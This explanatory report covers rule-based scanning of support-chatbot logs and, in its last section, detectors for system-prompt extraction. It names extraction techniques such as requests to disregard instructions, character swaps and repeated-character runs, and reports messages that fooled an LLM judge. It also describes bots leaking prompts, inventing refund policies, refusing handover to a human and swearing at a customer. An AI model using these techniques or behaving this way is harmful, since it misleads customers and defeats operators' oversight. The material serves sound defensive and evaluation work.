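# Rule-based detection of known failures in chatbot deployments: prompt leaks, missing escalation and false facts

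## What is a failure signature, and what can a scanner read?

Rule-based detection checks a system against a fixed list of tests written in advance. Companies can use it on chatbots, programs that answer their customers in ordinary language. Many chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model generates its replies during the conversation, so the company cannot review every answer before customers see it. But the company can collect the ways in which chatbots have failed before and search for the traces those failures leave.

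A bot may disclose its confidential instructions, fail to pass a customer on to a person, or state something false about the company's products and policies. Invented facts have already had legal consequences. *The 7 failure modes*, part of the documentation for chatbot-auditor, an open-source library that scans support conversations, cites Air Canada, which had to honour a refund its chatbot made up. It also cites Cursor, a maker of programming software, whose support bot invented a cancellation policy and set off mass cancellations.

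A scanner is a program that applies fixed rules to a conversation log, a single message or a bot's instructions, and reports what it finds. It can only read text that somebody has stored.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The model is one of several components in a chatbot. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the usual arrangement. The company writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. A retrieval component picks out passages from a knowledge base of documents that seem relevant to the customer's question and adds them to the model's input. Filters may screen incoming messages and outgoing replies. Many bots also have tools, which are functions that the model can call, for example to look up an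 order or open a support ticket.

The log is the stored record of all this. Logs vary in how much they hold, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for recording what software does, gives a good idea of what they can include.

| Part | What it does | What the log can hold |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sets the bot's task, tone and limits | The text of the instructions |
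| Model | Writes the replies | Messages in and out, the model's name, the reason it stopped writing |
| Knowledge base | Supplies company documents | The search query, and an identifier and relevance score for each document |
| Tools | Look things up or carry out actions | The tool's name, the values passed to it, the result |

Almost all of the text in the right-hand column is optional. By default, OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, messages or replies, because they are bulky and often contain personal data. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log. Developers may also truncate messages. The log need only include a retrieved document's identifier and score, so a scanner that compares a reply with its source may need to fetch the document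 separately, and the document may have been edited since. Whoever configures the logging therefore decides which failures a scanner can find months later. The field names could also change, because the conventions have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *gen ai* page now marks them as moved to a separate repository.

Some faults do not show in a chatbot's replies, so storing only the replies would be simpler but would miss them. IMDA gives the example of a bot that answers correctly by luck after its search step fetches irrelevant documents. Only the retrieval record would show that fault.

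### An invented shop assistant

Suppose that a kitchenware shop runs an assistant with this system prompt:

> You are the assistant of a kitchenware shop. Be friendly and brief. Customers may return goods within 14 days. Offer refunds up to 50 dollars without asking a supervisor for approval.

The assistant can search the shop's help pages, which also list a 14-day return period. It has one tool, for looking up orders. The prompt has no rule on handing a customer over to a person.

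In one logged conversation, a customer writes at 14:02 that her new kettle leaks and asks how long she has to return it. The assistant searches the help pages, and the log records the identifier of the returns page. At 14:03 the assistant replies, "You can return it within 30 days." She asks what it can do for her today, and it answers, "I can offer refunds up to 50 dollars without asking a supervisor for approval." At 14:05 she writes that she would rather speak to a person. The assistant replies that it is happy to help her right here. The log contains no transfer, and the conversation ends at 14:07.

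The chatbot failed in three ways in five minutes. The 30-day figure is false. The remark about supervisors is a system prompt leak, a reply that discloses the content of the system prompt to someone who was not meant to have it. The leak came in answer to an ordinary question, without any attack. The customer also never reached a person.

### Three kinds of rule

A failure signature is a pattern in text or events that has accompanied a known failure and can be written as a rule. A structural check tests what a system prompt or configuration contains, lacks or contradicts, without running the model. Signatures apply mostly to logs and structural checks mostly to instructions, but both use the same three forms of rule.

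A **presence rule** fires when a pattern occurs. Programmers usually write the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. In the expression `\d+ days?`, `\d` stands for any digit, the plus sign means "one or more", and the question mark makes the letter before it optional. The expression matches "1 day", "14 days" and the "30 days" in the log. Round brackets and a vertical bar give alternatives, so `(speak|talk) to a (person|human)` matches four phrases, including the customer's request at 14:05. chatbot-auditor finds promises with regular expressions for phrases such as "we guarantee" and "free of charge".

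A regular expression matches exact patterns of characters. `\d+ days?` finds every "30 days" in a million messages with almost no computation. But it misses "thirty days" and "a month", and it matches "delivery takes 3 days", which has nothing to do with returns.

An **absence rule** fires when a required element is missing. Run on the shop's system prompt, it would report that there is no instruction about handing over to a person. In a log, the requirement usually depends on something that happened earlier. For example, one of chatbot-auditor's detectors checks the next reply after a customer asks for a human. It reports a failure unless that reply comes from a human agent or contains a phrase confirming a transfer. It would flag the assistant's offer at 14:05.

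A **comparison rule** fires when a bot's statement disagrees with a reference set, which contains the company's approved facts, policies or records. For the reply at 14:03, the scanner would extract the number 30, look up the return period, find 14 and report the conflict. chatbot-auditor lets a company supply a file of policies and sorts each promise into allowed, disallowed or unverifiable. Without the file, the library can only apply a presence rule, flagging every promise for a person to review.

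As that fallback shows, a presence rule needs only the text, but absence and comparison rules also need a separate record of requirements and correct facts, because the text alone doesn't show what it omits or gets wrong. For the shop's prompt, someone must already have written down that a support bot must have a route to a person and that the return period is 14 days.

Ordinary source code checkers had the same limit. In *Using Specifications to Check Source Code*, Evans (1994) observed that they caught only simple anomalies because they had no information about what the code was for. His tool, LCLint, compared C programs with a separate formal description of what each part should do. If the description did not list anything a function could change, the function was not allowed to change anything visible to the rest of the program.

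System prompts have no such convention. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt as the de facto source code of an LLM application. The defects they catalogue include missing details, missing context and conflicting instructions. They write that the model tends to guess when the prompt is unclear or leaves out something it needs. The shop's assistant guessed that it should keep the customer talking.

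Whether a presence rule's match is a fault can depend on outside knowledge. A rule that searches system prompts for "without asking a supervisor" will find the shop's refund line, but the manager may have written that line on purpose, to spare staff the small cases. Only a written refund policy could settle the question, and checking the line against it would be a comparison. When a comparison finds a mismatch, it does not show which side is wrong. Evans noted that the inconsistencies his tool reported sometimes exposed errors in the specification rather than in the code. If the shop extended its return period to 30 days last week and nobody updated the reference set, the scanner will report a correct reply as false.

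### Older scanners

The structural check descends from the linter, a program that examines source code without running it. *Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978) describes the original, which looked for problems such as variables used before they were given a value. When lint was given only some of a larger program's files, it reported functions as missing even though they were in the other files. A scanner that is given the shop's system prompt but not its other settings can make the same mistake, and report a missing handover that the shop has set up in its help-desk software.

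Signatures come from virus scanning. An IBM patent, *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, describes scanners that search files for short strings of bytes. It stresses that these strings are difficult to choose, because each must always appear when the virus is present and hardly ever in a harmless program. Virus Bulletin's *Cooperative heuristics* (2006) shows how a signature can fail, using an imaginary virus that contains the words "apple, banana, orange in a basket". A signature cut from the middle of that phrase catches the original but misses versions with a yellow basket or with the fruit in a different order. The article suggests combining several very short signatures, each too generic to use alone.

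Intrusion detection, the search for attacks in network traffic and system records, adopted the same approach. *Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2001 guide from the US standards institute NIST, defined a signature as a pattern of events that corresponds to a known attack. According to the guide, signature-based systems raised few false alarms and reliably diagnosed the use of specific attack tools, but they detected only attacks they already had signatures for, and tightly written signatures missed variants of common attacks. The guide also reported that most systems watching a network could detect that an attack had begun but not whether it had succeeded. A chatbot scanner that reads only the customers' messages has the same limitation, because any damage is in the replies. NIST replaced the guide with *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007).

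IMDA describes rule-based evaluators as simple, cheap and deterministic. It considers them suited to criteria that anyone can verify, but warns that they may miss paraphrases and unusual spellings. A model-based judge, which uses a language model or trained classifier instead of a fixed rule to assess text, copes better with open-ended text but costs more. If the judge is a general-purpose language model, it may also give different verdicts on the same text in different runs.

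### Stored logs, live messages and test messages

When a rule runs affects what it can accomplish. The simplest arrangement is to run it on stored logs. As chatbot-auditor's *Detect the 7 ways AI chatbots silently fail customers* explains, the library works on conversations that a company already has, so nobody needs to alter the running bot. The scanner can read the whole exchange, including how it ended, but it runs too late to intervene. NIST noted the same limit for intrusion detection systems that analyse events in batches.

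A scanner that checks messages live, between the model and the customer, can intervene before a message is delivered. It could have held back the sentence about supervisors at the shop. However, it has less text to work with because the rest of the conversation has not happened yet. At 14:05 it can detect that the customer wants a person, but it has to wait to determine whether a transfer follows.

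The company can also send the bot test messages and scan the replies. The tester chooses the question and knows the right answer in advance, which makes comparison rules much easier to write. For example, the tester could ask about returns in twenty phrasings and look for "14 days" in each reply. IMDA recommends varying the wording and repeating the runs, because an LLM's output is partly random and a single pass may be luck. Tests do not reproduce everything that real customers write, so they supplement reading the logs. Some tools, such as the LILAC toolkit from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, both flag problematic replies while a bot is in operation and include a battery of tests. LILAC covers 24 types of harmful content, which MITRE drew from reports of real incidents.

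### Recall, false positive rate and precision

A scanner will make mistakes whatever it reads, and three numbers describe them. Suppose the shop runs one rule over 1,000 conversations, and staff then read them all to check what happened. The counts are invented.

| | Real failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

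- **Recall** is the share of real failures that the scanner flags: 40 of 50, or 80 percent.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 19 of 950, or 2 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real failures: 40 of 59, or about 68 percent.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. In the table, the false positive rate is 2 percent, yet about a third of the alarms are false, because harmless conversations far outnumber failures. Precision, unlike the other two figures, depends on how common the failure is. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is of little help because a scanner that never flagged anything would score 95 percent, close to this scanner's 97.1 percent.

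Precision most directly affects the people who review the alarms. Johnson argued in 1978 that warnings about possible bugs are acceptable only in proportion to the real bugs among them, and that when this share is too small, the warnings lose credibility and bury the important ones. Recall is harder to notice from day to day and harder to measure. Staff can calculate precision by checking the 59 alarms, but to find the ten failures the rule missed, someone has to read the other 941 conversations, or at least a random sample of them.

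## How does a scanner find known failures in conversation logs?

A log scanner turns stored conversations into a list of findings in five steps. It imports the log, identifies who wrote each message, cleans up the text, applies its detectors and reports the results. Each detector is code that checks for one kind of failure, and it contains the rule and the thresholds at which the rule fires.

chatbot-auditor is a convenient example because anyone can read its rules. It is a small and young project (version 0.1.0 came out in April 2026), and the developer of chatbot-auditor describes its algorithms as "mostly simple statistics". Its rules show how such a scanner works, but they are no standard for how one should.

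### From the log to a finding

Every help-desk system exports conversations in its own format. chatbot-auditor's *Adapters* describes how a small program called an adapter converts each source into one common format. The library has adapters for JSON and CSV files and for two customer service platforms, Intercom and Zendesk. The common format holds the messages in order, the speaker and time of each, and whether the platform recorded the conversation as resolved. The documentation also advises keeping the details of the original ticket so a reviewer can go back to it.

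The adapter then has to label the speakers. Different systems call the user a "visitor", "requester" or "end-user", and the adapter gives them all the same label. Bots and human agents need separate labels because some rules check only the bot's messages. If the import labels the bot's replies as a human agent's, those rules will skip them and report no failures, even if the replies contain some.

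Normalising the text removes differences that should not affect a match, such as capital letters, double spaces and leftover web formatting. Without it, a rule written with a straight apostrophe would miss the same phrase typed with a curly one. But normalising can also discard evidence, such as the capitals that show a customer was shouting.

As chatbot-auditor's *Detectors* explains, each detector then receives a whole conversation and returns a list of findings, which may be empty. chatbot-auditor has seven detectors and runs five by default. The other two, which check the bot's promises and factual claims, are optional. No detector uses another's results. According to the documentation, the rules can process tens of thousands of conversations per second on a single processor core.

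chatbot-auditor's *Write a custom detector* shows what a finding contains. It names the conversation and the failure, quotes the messages that triggered the rule, and gives their positions in the log. It also has a severity, for how bad the failure would be, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

chatbot-auditor's *Your first audit* runs the scanner on an invented log of eight messages. A customer asks for a refund and gives the order number. The bot replies with a link to a help page. The customer has already read that page and asks for someone to process the refund, and the bot sends the same link. When the customer asks for a real person, the bot asks for the order number. The customer writes that this is useless, and the bot sends the link a third time. The platform recorded the conversation as resolved. The scanner reports three failures:

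| Failure | Evidence | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answer | Three similar replies, and the customer's word "useless" | Medium | 0.65 |
| Refused request for a person | One request, no transfer | Medium | 0.70 |
| Silent departure | No thanks or similar from the customer, yet marked as resolved | High | 0.85 |

All three findings are fair. But the bot also asked for an order number that the customer had given in the first message, and the scanner missed this because none of its rules covers it.

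Whoever writes a detector chooses its confidence figures, though they look like probabilities. The tutorial's sample detector, which flags slow replies, gives every finding a confidence of 0.9. The tutorial also suggests reviewing findings below 0.7 and acting on those above. A company that followed this advice here would act on the silent departure, which is a guess about why somebody stopped typing, and only review the repeated answer, which anyone can confirm by reading the log.

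### Repeated answers

The first detector looks for a bot that keeps giving the same answer. It ignores replies shorter than 15 characters, since one "OK" always matches another. It then compares the remaining replies in pairs and scores each pair's similarity from 0 to 1.

By default, the similarity depends on shared characters. The library uses SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library, which finds the longest stretch of text that two strings have in common, then looks for further matches on either side of it. If M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings, then:

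`similarity = 2M / T`

The replies "Please check our FAQ." and "Please check the FAQ." each have 21 characters, 18 of which match, so their similarity is 36/42, or about 0.86. This is just above the default threshold of 0.85, so the detector counts them as the same answer. It fires when it finds at least three such replies.

It does not require all three to resemble each other, however. Suppose that a bot gives replies A, B and C, with these similarities:

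| Pair | Similarity | Linked? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.91 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.88 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.79 | No |

The detector links every pair of replies that reaches 0.85, then groups the replies into connected components, which are sets where each reply can be reached from any other by following links. A and C are not linked directly, but both are linked to B, so the three replies form one group and the detector fires. If the rule required every pair in a group to reach 0.85, the largest group would have two replies and the detector would report nothing.

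This grouping suits a bot that changes a few words each time. The small changes add up, so A and C differ more from each other, but B is close enough to both to connect them. The grouping also catches interrupted loops, as in the refund example, where the request for an order number came between the second and third links. However, a long chain of small changes can join replies that have little in common. The wording of the finding can also mislead, because it calls the replies "consecutive" and gives a pairwise similarity of at least 0.85. The replies in the refund example were not consecutive, and the similarity between A and C would be below 0.85.

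Correct answers can also resemble each other. Suppose a customer of the kitchenware shop asks about three parcels in turn. The bot first replies, "Your order 51873 has shipped and will arrive on Monday." The next two replies have the same wording, but with order 51902 and Friday, then order 51940 and Tuesday. By the formula above, the three similarities are 0.89, 0.88 and 0.92. The detector reports a loop, even though each reply gave the customer new information.

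A bot that sends a customer to the same help page three times is stuck, but the detector will miss it if the replies share too few characters. This probably matters more for an LLM, which writes each reply from scratch, than for older bots that chose from stored answers. The detector also misses a customer who gives up after two identical replies, unless the company lowers the minimum from three to two.

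### Silent departure

Some customers leave without getting what they came for and never complain. The second detector tries to find them with an absence rule. In conversations with at least two messages each from the customer and the bot, it searches the customer's messages for signs of satisfaction such as "thanks", "got it" or "perfect". If it finds none and the conversation has ended, it reports a failure. The severity is higher when the platform recorded the conversation as resolved.

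Many satisfied customers leave without saying anything. Someone who asks when the shop opens and whether it has parking, and gets two correct answers, may just close the window. The detector will report this as a silent departure, probably with high severity, because the platform had good reason to mark the conversation as resolved. A company would also raise the severity of all these findings if it imported its logs with an unchanged copy of the documentation's sample code for a custom adapter, which marks every conversation as resolved.

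The detector can also classify a complaint as satisfaction, because it searches for its phrases anywhere in the customer's messages. If a customer writes "I never got it" about a missing parcel, the detector matches "got it", and that one match prevents it from flagging the conversation. A polite "thanks" at the start has the same effect, whatever happens afterwards.

Customers' departures are easier to interpret in bulk than individually. *Where and Why is My Bot Failing?* (Yaeli and Zeltyn, 2021) presents a tool for chatbots that follow a scripted flow. For each step in the script, it shows how many customers reached it, how many left there, and how these numbers change over time. If departures at one step suddenly double, something has probably broken, even if many of the people who left were satisfied. An LLM chatbot need not follow a script, but a company could group its conversations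 by topic and watch for a similar jump in departures.

### Falling sentiment

The third detector looks for customers who become more upset as the conversation goes on. It needs at least three messages from the customer and scores each one from -1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). By default, it calculates the score by counting words from a positive list and a negative list. The detector fires if the average score for the last third of the customer's messages is below -0.2 and at least 0.4 lower than the average for the first third.

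Suppose a customer's six messages score 0.3, 0.1, 0, -0.2, -0.4 and -0.6. The first two average 0.2 and the last two average -0.5. The drop is 0.7 and the final average is below -0.2, so the detector fires. The second condition excludes a customer who goes from delighted to neutral.

The rule detects a fall in sentiment, so it misses customers who were angry from the start. A customer whose messages score -0.7, -0.6 and -0.8 is unhappy throughout, but the average has only dropped by 0.1. chatbot-auditor's *LLM & embedding backends* acknowledges that sarcasm also defeats the word lists: "Great, another link" contains a positive word. Polite customers are just as hard to spot. The woman with the leaking kettle wrote nothing angry, even though she got a false answer and never reached a person.

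The word lists also don't show what a customer is unhappy about. Suppose a customer compliments the shop, the bot asks what is wrong with the toaster, and the customer replies that it is broken, smells awful and makes a horrible noise. If those words are on the negative list, the score falls sharply even though the conversation is going well. In a three-message conversation, the last third is a single message, so one description of a faulty product can be enough to cause this drop.

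### Embarrassing output

In 2024 the chatbot of DPD, a parcel delivery company, swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was. According to chatbot-auditor, screenshots of the conversation drew over a million views on social media. The library cites the incident as the model for its fourth detector, which searches the bot's messages for patterns in four categories:

- profanity
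- criticism of the bot's own company
- endorsement of a competitor
- off-brand content, such as jokes, poems, opinions and politics

The DPD conversation falls into three of these. The swearing is the easiest to catch, because a list of swear words is short and rarely changes. A poem is harder to catch because it has no fixed vocabulary. A rule can look for an introduction such as "here is a poem", but if the bot starts with the first verse, the rule has to rely on the words of the poem. According to the documentation, a joke in neutral language gets past the default patterns.

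The competitor category does nothing until the company supplies names, because the default list is empty. Even then, the scanner will miss recommendations of competitors that aren't on the list.

The scanner raises false alarms on words that are fine in context. If the kitchenware shop sells a cookbook with a swear word in its title, the bot has to use the title to confirm an order, and each confirmation could raise an alarm. The shop could exempt the title, but it would have to add an exemption for each such book.

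Timing matters more for this detector than for the other three. A customer can post a screenshot within a minute, so the message would most likely already be public by the time a nightly scan found it. The scan could still help the company find out whether the bot had written similar things to other customers.

### A benchmark of invented conversations

chatbot-auditor comes with a benchmark, a standard test for measuring its detectors. chatbot-auditor's *Changelog* lists its two parts: a program that generates artificial conversations, and a script that runs the detectors on them and calculates precision, recall and F1. The generator is deterministic, so anyone who runs it with the same settings should get the same conversations.

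F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either recall (the share of failures it finds) or precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is low. A detector that finds half of the failures, with half of its alarms correct, has an F1 of 0.5.

The documentation highlights the repeated-answer detector's failure on "high paraphrase", a set of artificial conversations in which bots rotate through replies with the same meaning but different words. With its default settings, the detector scored 0.00, meaning it did not correctly identify any loops.

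The suggested remedy is to compare the replies by meaning. An embedding model is trained to convert texts into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The library can use such a model in place of the character comparison, with a lower threshold of 0.75. The documentation reports that users have reached an F1 of at least 0.85 on the same conversations with this method. It does not name the users or describe their tests, so the figure is weak evidence, though comparing meanings could plausibly work better here. The results are also harder to check, because a reviewer can see by hand why two strings share 18 characters but not why a model gave two sentences similar lists.

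Even a good score on this benchmark would be little evidence of how well the scanner works on real customers' conversations. The project supplies both the rules and the artificial conversations, so the test mainly shows whether the code catches failures in the form the developer expected. For example, if the healthy conversations all end with "thanks", the silent-departure detector will raise no false alarms, and the benchmark will not show how often real customers leave satisfied without saying so. The documentation recommends running the comparison on the company's own data before changing methods, which requires someone to read a sample of conversations and label the failures.

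### Rules and classifiers on real logs

Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues at IBM (2017) did this labelling for two commercial chatbots in *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents*. They looked for conversations so bad that a person should have stepped in. Company A's bot helped online shoppers, and company B's gave technical support for software. Four experts read each of 1,100 conversations from company A and 200 from company B, and a conversation counted as egregious if at least three experts agreed. They found 95 at company A and 16 at company B, roughly 8 percent of each sample.

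The researchers then compared three methods. The first was a fixed rule that flagged a conversation if the bot replied that it was "not trained" to answer or the customer asked for a human. The second was a classifier trained on the conversation text. The third was a classifier trained on signs of trouble in both sides' behaviour, including repeated replies from the bot, rephrased questions and negative emotion from the customer, and combinations such as an angry message followed by a "not trained" reply.

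The detectors in chatbot-auditor also use several of these signs, but each sign has its own threshold and raises its own alarm. The IBM classifier learned a weight for each sign from the labelled conversations and added up the weighted signs, so several weak signs could raise an alarm even if none was strong enough alone.

The results for egregious conversations were:

| Method | Company | Precision | Recall | F1 |
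|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Text classifier | A | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour classifier | A | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Fixed rule | B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Text classifier | B | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour classifier | B | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

By these figures, the rule flagged about 180 conversations at company A and found 51 of the 95 bad ones. The behaviour classifier found 75 of them and flagged only about 160 conversations, so reviewers had slightly less to read.

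The researchers trained both classifiers only on company A's conversations, then tested all three methods on company B's. The rule found 2 of the 16 bad conversations, the text classifier found 1, and the behaviour classifier found 13. With only 16 bad conversations, each one moves recall by about 6 percentage points, but the gap is too wide for one or two cases to explain. It seems that the words that signal a failure differ from company to company, while behaviour such as rephrasing a question carries over.

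Sandbank and colleagues also read 26 bad conversations from company A that only the behaviour classifier had caught. The bot had typically misunderstood the question, or had understood it but given an unsatisfying answer. It had not said it couldn't help, so the rule had no "not trained" reply to match. An LLM bot may well fail this way more often, since it can answer almost anything fluently.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to rules. The IBM rule had only two conditions, and the study did not test a larger set like chatbot-auditor's. The target, "a conversation that a person should have saved", also covers many kinds of failure, and a signature works best on one specific kind. Still, more than half of even the best method's alarms were false.

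### Language models as readers

The IBM study predates both LLM chatbots and the use of LLMs to read conversations. More recent research is mostly about how well model-based judges agree with people.

In a university thesis, Duenschede tested several models as judges of a German-language chatbot for a webshop that sells seminars. The best method combined pass-or-fail verdicts from LLM judges on five criteria with a conventional measure of whether the bot's search had found the right documents. Its F1 against human ratings, averaged over the classes, was 0.918. The judges tended to be too strict, which in a log scanner would mean extra false alarms. The score is not comparable with the much lower ones in the IBM table, because Duenschede used prepared test questions for a single bot, while the IBM team searched for rare failures in real customer messages.

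*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) presents a benchmark for LLMs that judge chatbot conversations. One LLM plays the user and talks to a chatbot in several languages, a strong LLM rates the conversations first, and human annotations then set the standard for the judges being tested. Like chatbot-auditor's benchmark, it uses artificial conversations, but people decide which ones are good or bad, which makes the test more independent of the systems it measures.

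Neither project ran fixed rules and an LLM judge over the same customer logs, so it remains uncertain how much better the judge does on real failures. chatbot-auditor lets a company replace its sentiment word lists with LLM calls, but according to the project, making one call per message will take up most of the scanning time on large logs.

A company could save money by running the rules first and sending only the flagged conversations to the judge. The judge would remove many false alarms, but it could not find bad conversations that the rules had missed. With the IBM rule as the first stage at company A, even a perfect judge would find at most 54 percent of the bad conversations.

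## Can signatures recognise an attempt to extract the system prompt?

An extraction attempt is one or more user messages meant to make the model reveal its system prompt. It is a form of prompt injection, in which someone gives a model text meant to override the deploying company's instructions. Signatures can recognise attempts with familiar wording but miss most others, so many scanners add methods that compare meaning or learn from examples.

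A match shows only that somebody tried to extract the prompt, and a leak can also happen without any attempt, as it did at the kitchenware shop. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests an extreme case, in which researchers try to work out a secret number from a model's answers to harmless, unrelated messages. A scanner that reads only the users' messages would find nothing to match in that case.

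### A test with 11,000 attempts

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source tools on extraction attempts: LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. They built a chatbot that answers questions about stored documents, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and gave it a short system prompt. They then wrote attempts that used five techniques:

- a plain request for the instructions
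- a request to disregard earlier instructions
- a long run of repeated characters between the system prompt and the request
- a demand that the reply begin with words of agreement
- letters swapped for similar-looking digits and symbols

These techniques, alone and in combination, gave 11 classes of attack. The researchers collected 1,000 attempts for each class, keeping only those that reliably extracted the system prompt, and added 1,000 harmless messages.

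The 11,000 attempts are all variations on hand-written examples, so they are less varied than one might expect from such a large set. Most of them also depend on the weaknesses of an old model. When the researchers tried them on two newer models, which are now old as well, about 2 percent worked on GPT-4o and 19 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test mainly shows how well scanners recognise techniques that were already public.

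### Keyword and YARA rules

The simplest scanner has a list of suspicious phrases. Vigil writes its list in YARA, a format that malware analysts use to search files. *GenTI* (2026) divides a YARA rule into four parts: a header with the rule's name, a "meta" section with background information, a "strings" section with the patterns, and a condition that specifies which patterns must match. This rule would find customers of the kitchenware shop who ask about the return period:

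```
rule return_period_question
{
    meta:
        description = "Customer asks how long a return can take"
    strings:
        $action = /return|send back/ nocase
        $time = /how long|deadline|days/ nocase
    condition:
        $action and $time
}
```

The rule ignores capitalisation and matches only if both patterns occur. A rule for extraction attempts could have the same form, with verbs of disclosure in one pattern and names for the system prompt in the other. A rule can also require more matches. An example in *AutoPYara* (2026), which generates YARA rules for malware families, requires all five of its byte strings to be present.

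Normalising the text matters more here because many attackers disguise their wording. The rule layer in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) cleans up characters and spaces and decodes text in formats such as Base64 before it applies its patterns. These patterns include a separate category for system prompt extraction.

Vigil's YARA rules had a recall of 0.248 in the test by Gakh and Bahsi, so they missed about three quarters of the attempts. The researchers had expected 0.273. The rules cover requests to disregard earlier instructions, and three of the 11 classes contain such a request in undisguised letters. But some attempts in those classes used a verb that was not in the rules. Adding it would fix those cases, though an attacker could then choose another synonym. The rules also had no pattern for most of the plain requests, which don't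 ask the chatbot to disregard earlier instructions.

Adding signatures to a list catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, because people have innocent reasons to write about system prompts. A scanner can reduce this problem by giving each rule a weight. The scanner in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) adds 3.6 points for an attempt to override instructions and 2.8 for a sign of evasion, such as a request to encode the answer. If both occur, it adds another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. It subtracts 1.0 if the message only discusses system prompts or prompt injection, as a student's question might. It also records which rules fired, so a reviewer can check the score by hand.

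### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy matching finds text that is close to a listed phrase. Rebuff compares parts of the message with stored phrases and raises an alarm if the best match scores above 0.75. "Return period" and "r3turn p3riod" have a similarity of 22/26, or about 0.85, by the formula for repeated answers in the previous section. A fuzzy rule with this threshold would therefore catch the second spelling, which an exact rule would miss.

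In the test, Rebuff's fuzzy matching had a recall of 0.33 and raised no false alarms. Seven of the 11 classes contain a request to disregard instructions in some form, so a scanner that caught every such request would have had a recall of about 0.64. Fuzzy matching caught roughly half of them, including some with swapped letters, though those scored barely above the threshold. It also missed the same unlisted verb, because a synonym may share few letters with the word it replaces. It was much slower than the YARA rules.

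### Nearest-neighbour search

A scanner can get around synonyms by comparing meanings. It stores known attacks as lists of numbers, or embeddings, then converts each new message in the same way and looks for the closest stored attack. Both Vigil and Rebuff measure closeness with cosine similarity:

`similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)`

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. If the score for the closest stored attack is above a set threshold, the scanner raises an alarm.

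This method had a recall of 0.859 in Vigil and 0.875 in Rebuff, with false positive rates of about 1 percent. Gakh and Bahsi had loaded both tools with the same public collections of attacks, which mainly contain requests to disregard instructions. They then added examples with swapped letters to Rebuff's store and tested it again:

| Technique | Recall, original store | Recall, extended store |
|---|---|---|
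| Request to disregard instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Plain request | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Swapped letters | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| Repeated characters | 71.2% | 75.9% |

The new examples nearly eliminated the misses for swapped letters but made little difference to the plain requests and repeated characters. Nearest-neighbour search handles new wording much better than a phrase list, but it still works best on techniques already in its store of examples. The tools' default thresholds raised many false alarms, so the researchers chose new ones that worked well on the test messages. These would probably do worse on a real company's messages.

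### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless messages, then gives each new message a score between 0 and 1. It does not need a stored attack that resembles the message, but its developers cannot point to a rule that explains the score.

LLM Guard and Vigil used the same classifier, from the security company Protect AI. Their results differ, probably mostly because they apply different thresholds to its score:

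| Tool and threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.127 |
| Vigil, 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.050 |
| Vigil, 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.014 |

At the strictest threshold, the classifier missed about 350 of 11,000 attempts but flagged only 14 of the 1,000 harmless messages, while LLM Guard flagged 127. The company can choose the threshold in Vigil, but LLM Guard fixes it in the code and outputs only 0 or 1.

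Rebuff instead asks a general-purpose language model to judge the message. With GPT-4o as the judge and a threshold chosen by the researchers, it had a recall of 0.868 and a false positive rate of 0.021. A regular expression can miss attacks too, but a language model can also follow instructions that the attacker writes for it in the message. Gakh and Bahsi constructed messages that made GPT-4o rate an attack as harmless and still extracted the system prompt from the main model. They blamed the way Rebuff inserts the message into the judge's instructions, and concluded that a better model would not solve the problem.

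### One alarm or several

Each tool has a policy for turning its detectors' results into a verdict. Two of the policies include a canary word, a random string placed in the system prompt so that its appearance in a reply signals a leak.

| Tool | What raises an alarm | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | The classifier | 0.127 | 0.999 |
| Rebuff | Fuzzy matching, nearest-neighbour search, the judge or the canary word | 0.034 | 0.981 |
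| Vigil | YARA, the canary word, or the classifier and nearest-neighbour search together | 0.000 | 0.838 |

Only LLM Guard's figures are for the tool as a company would download it. In Rebuff, the researchers rewrote the canary word check because the original caught almost nothing, added code to handle invalid answers from the judge, and set a new threshold for the judge. They also set the nearest-neighbour thresholds in both Rebuff and Vigil.

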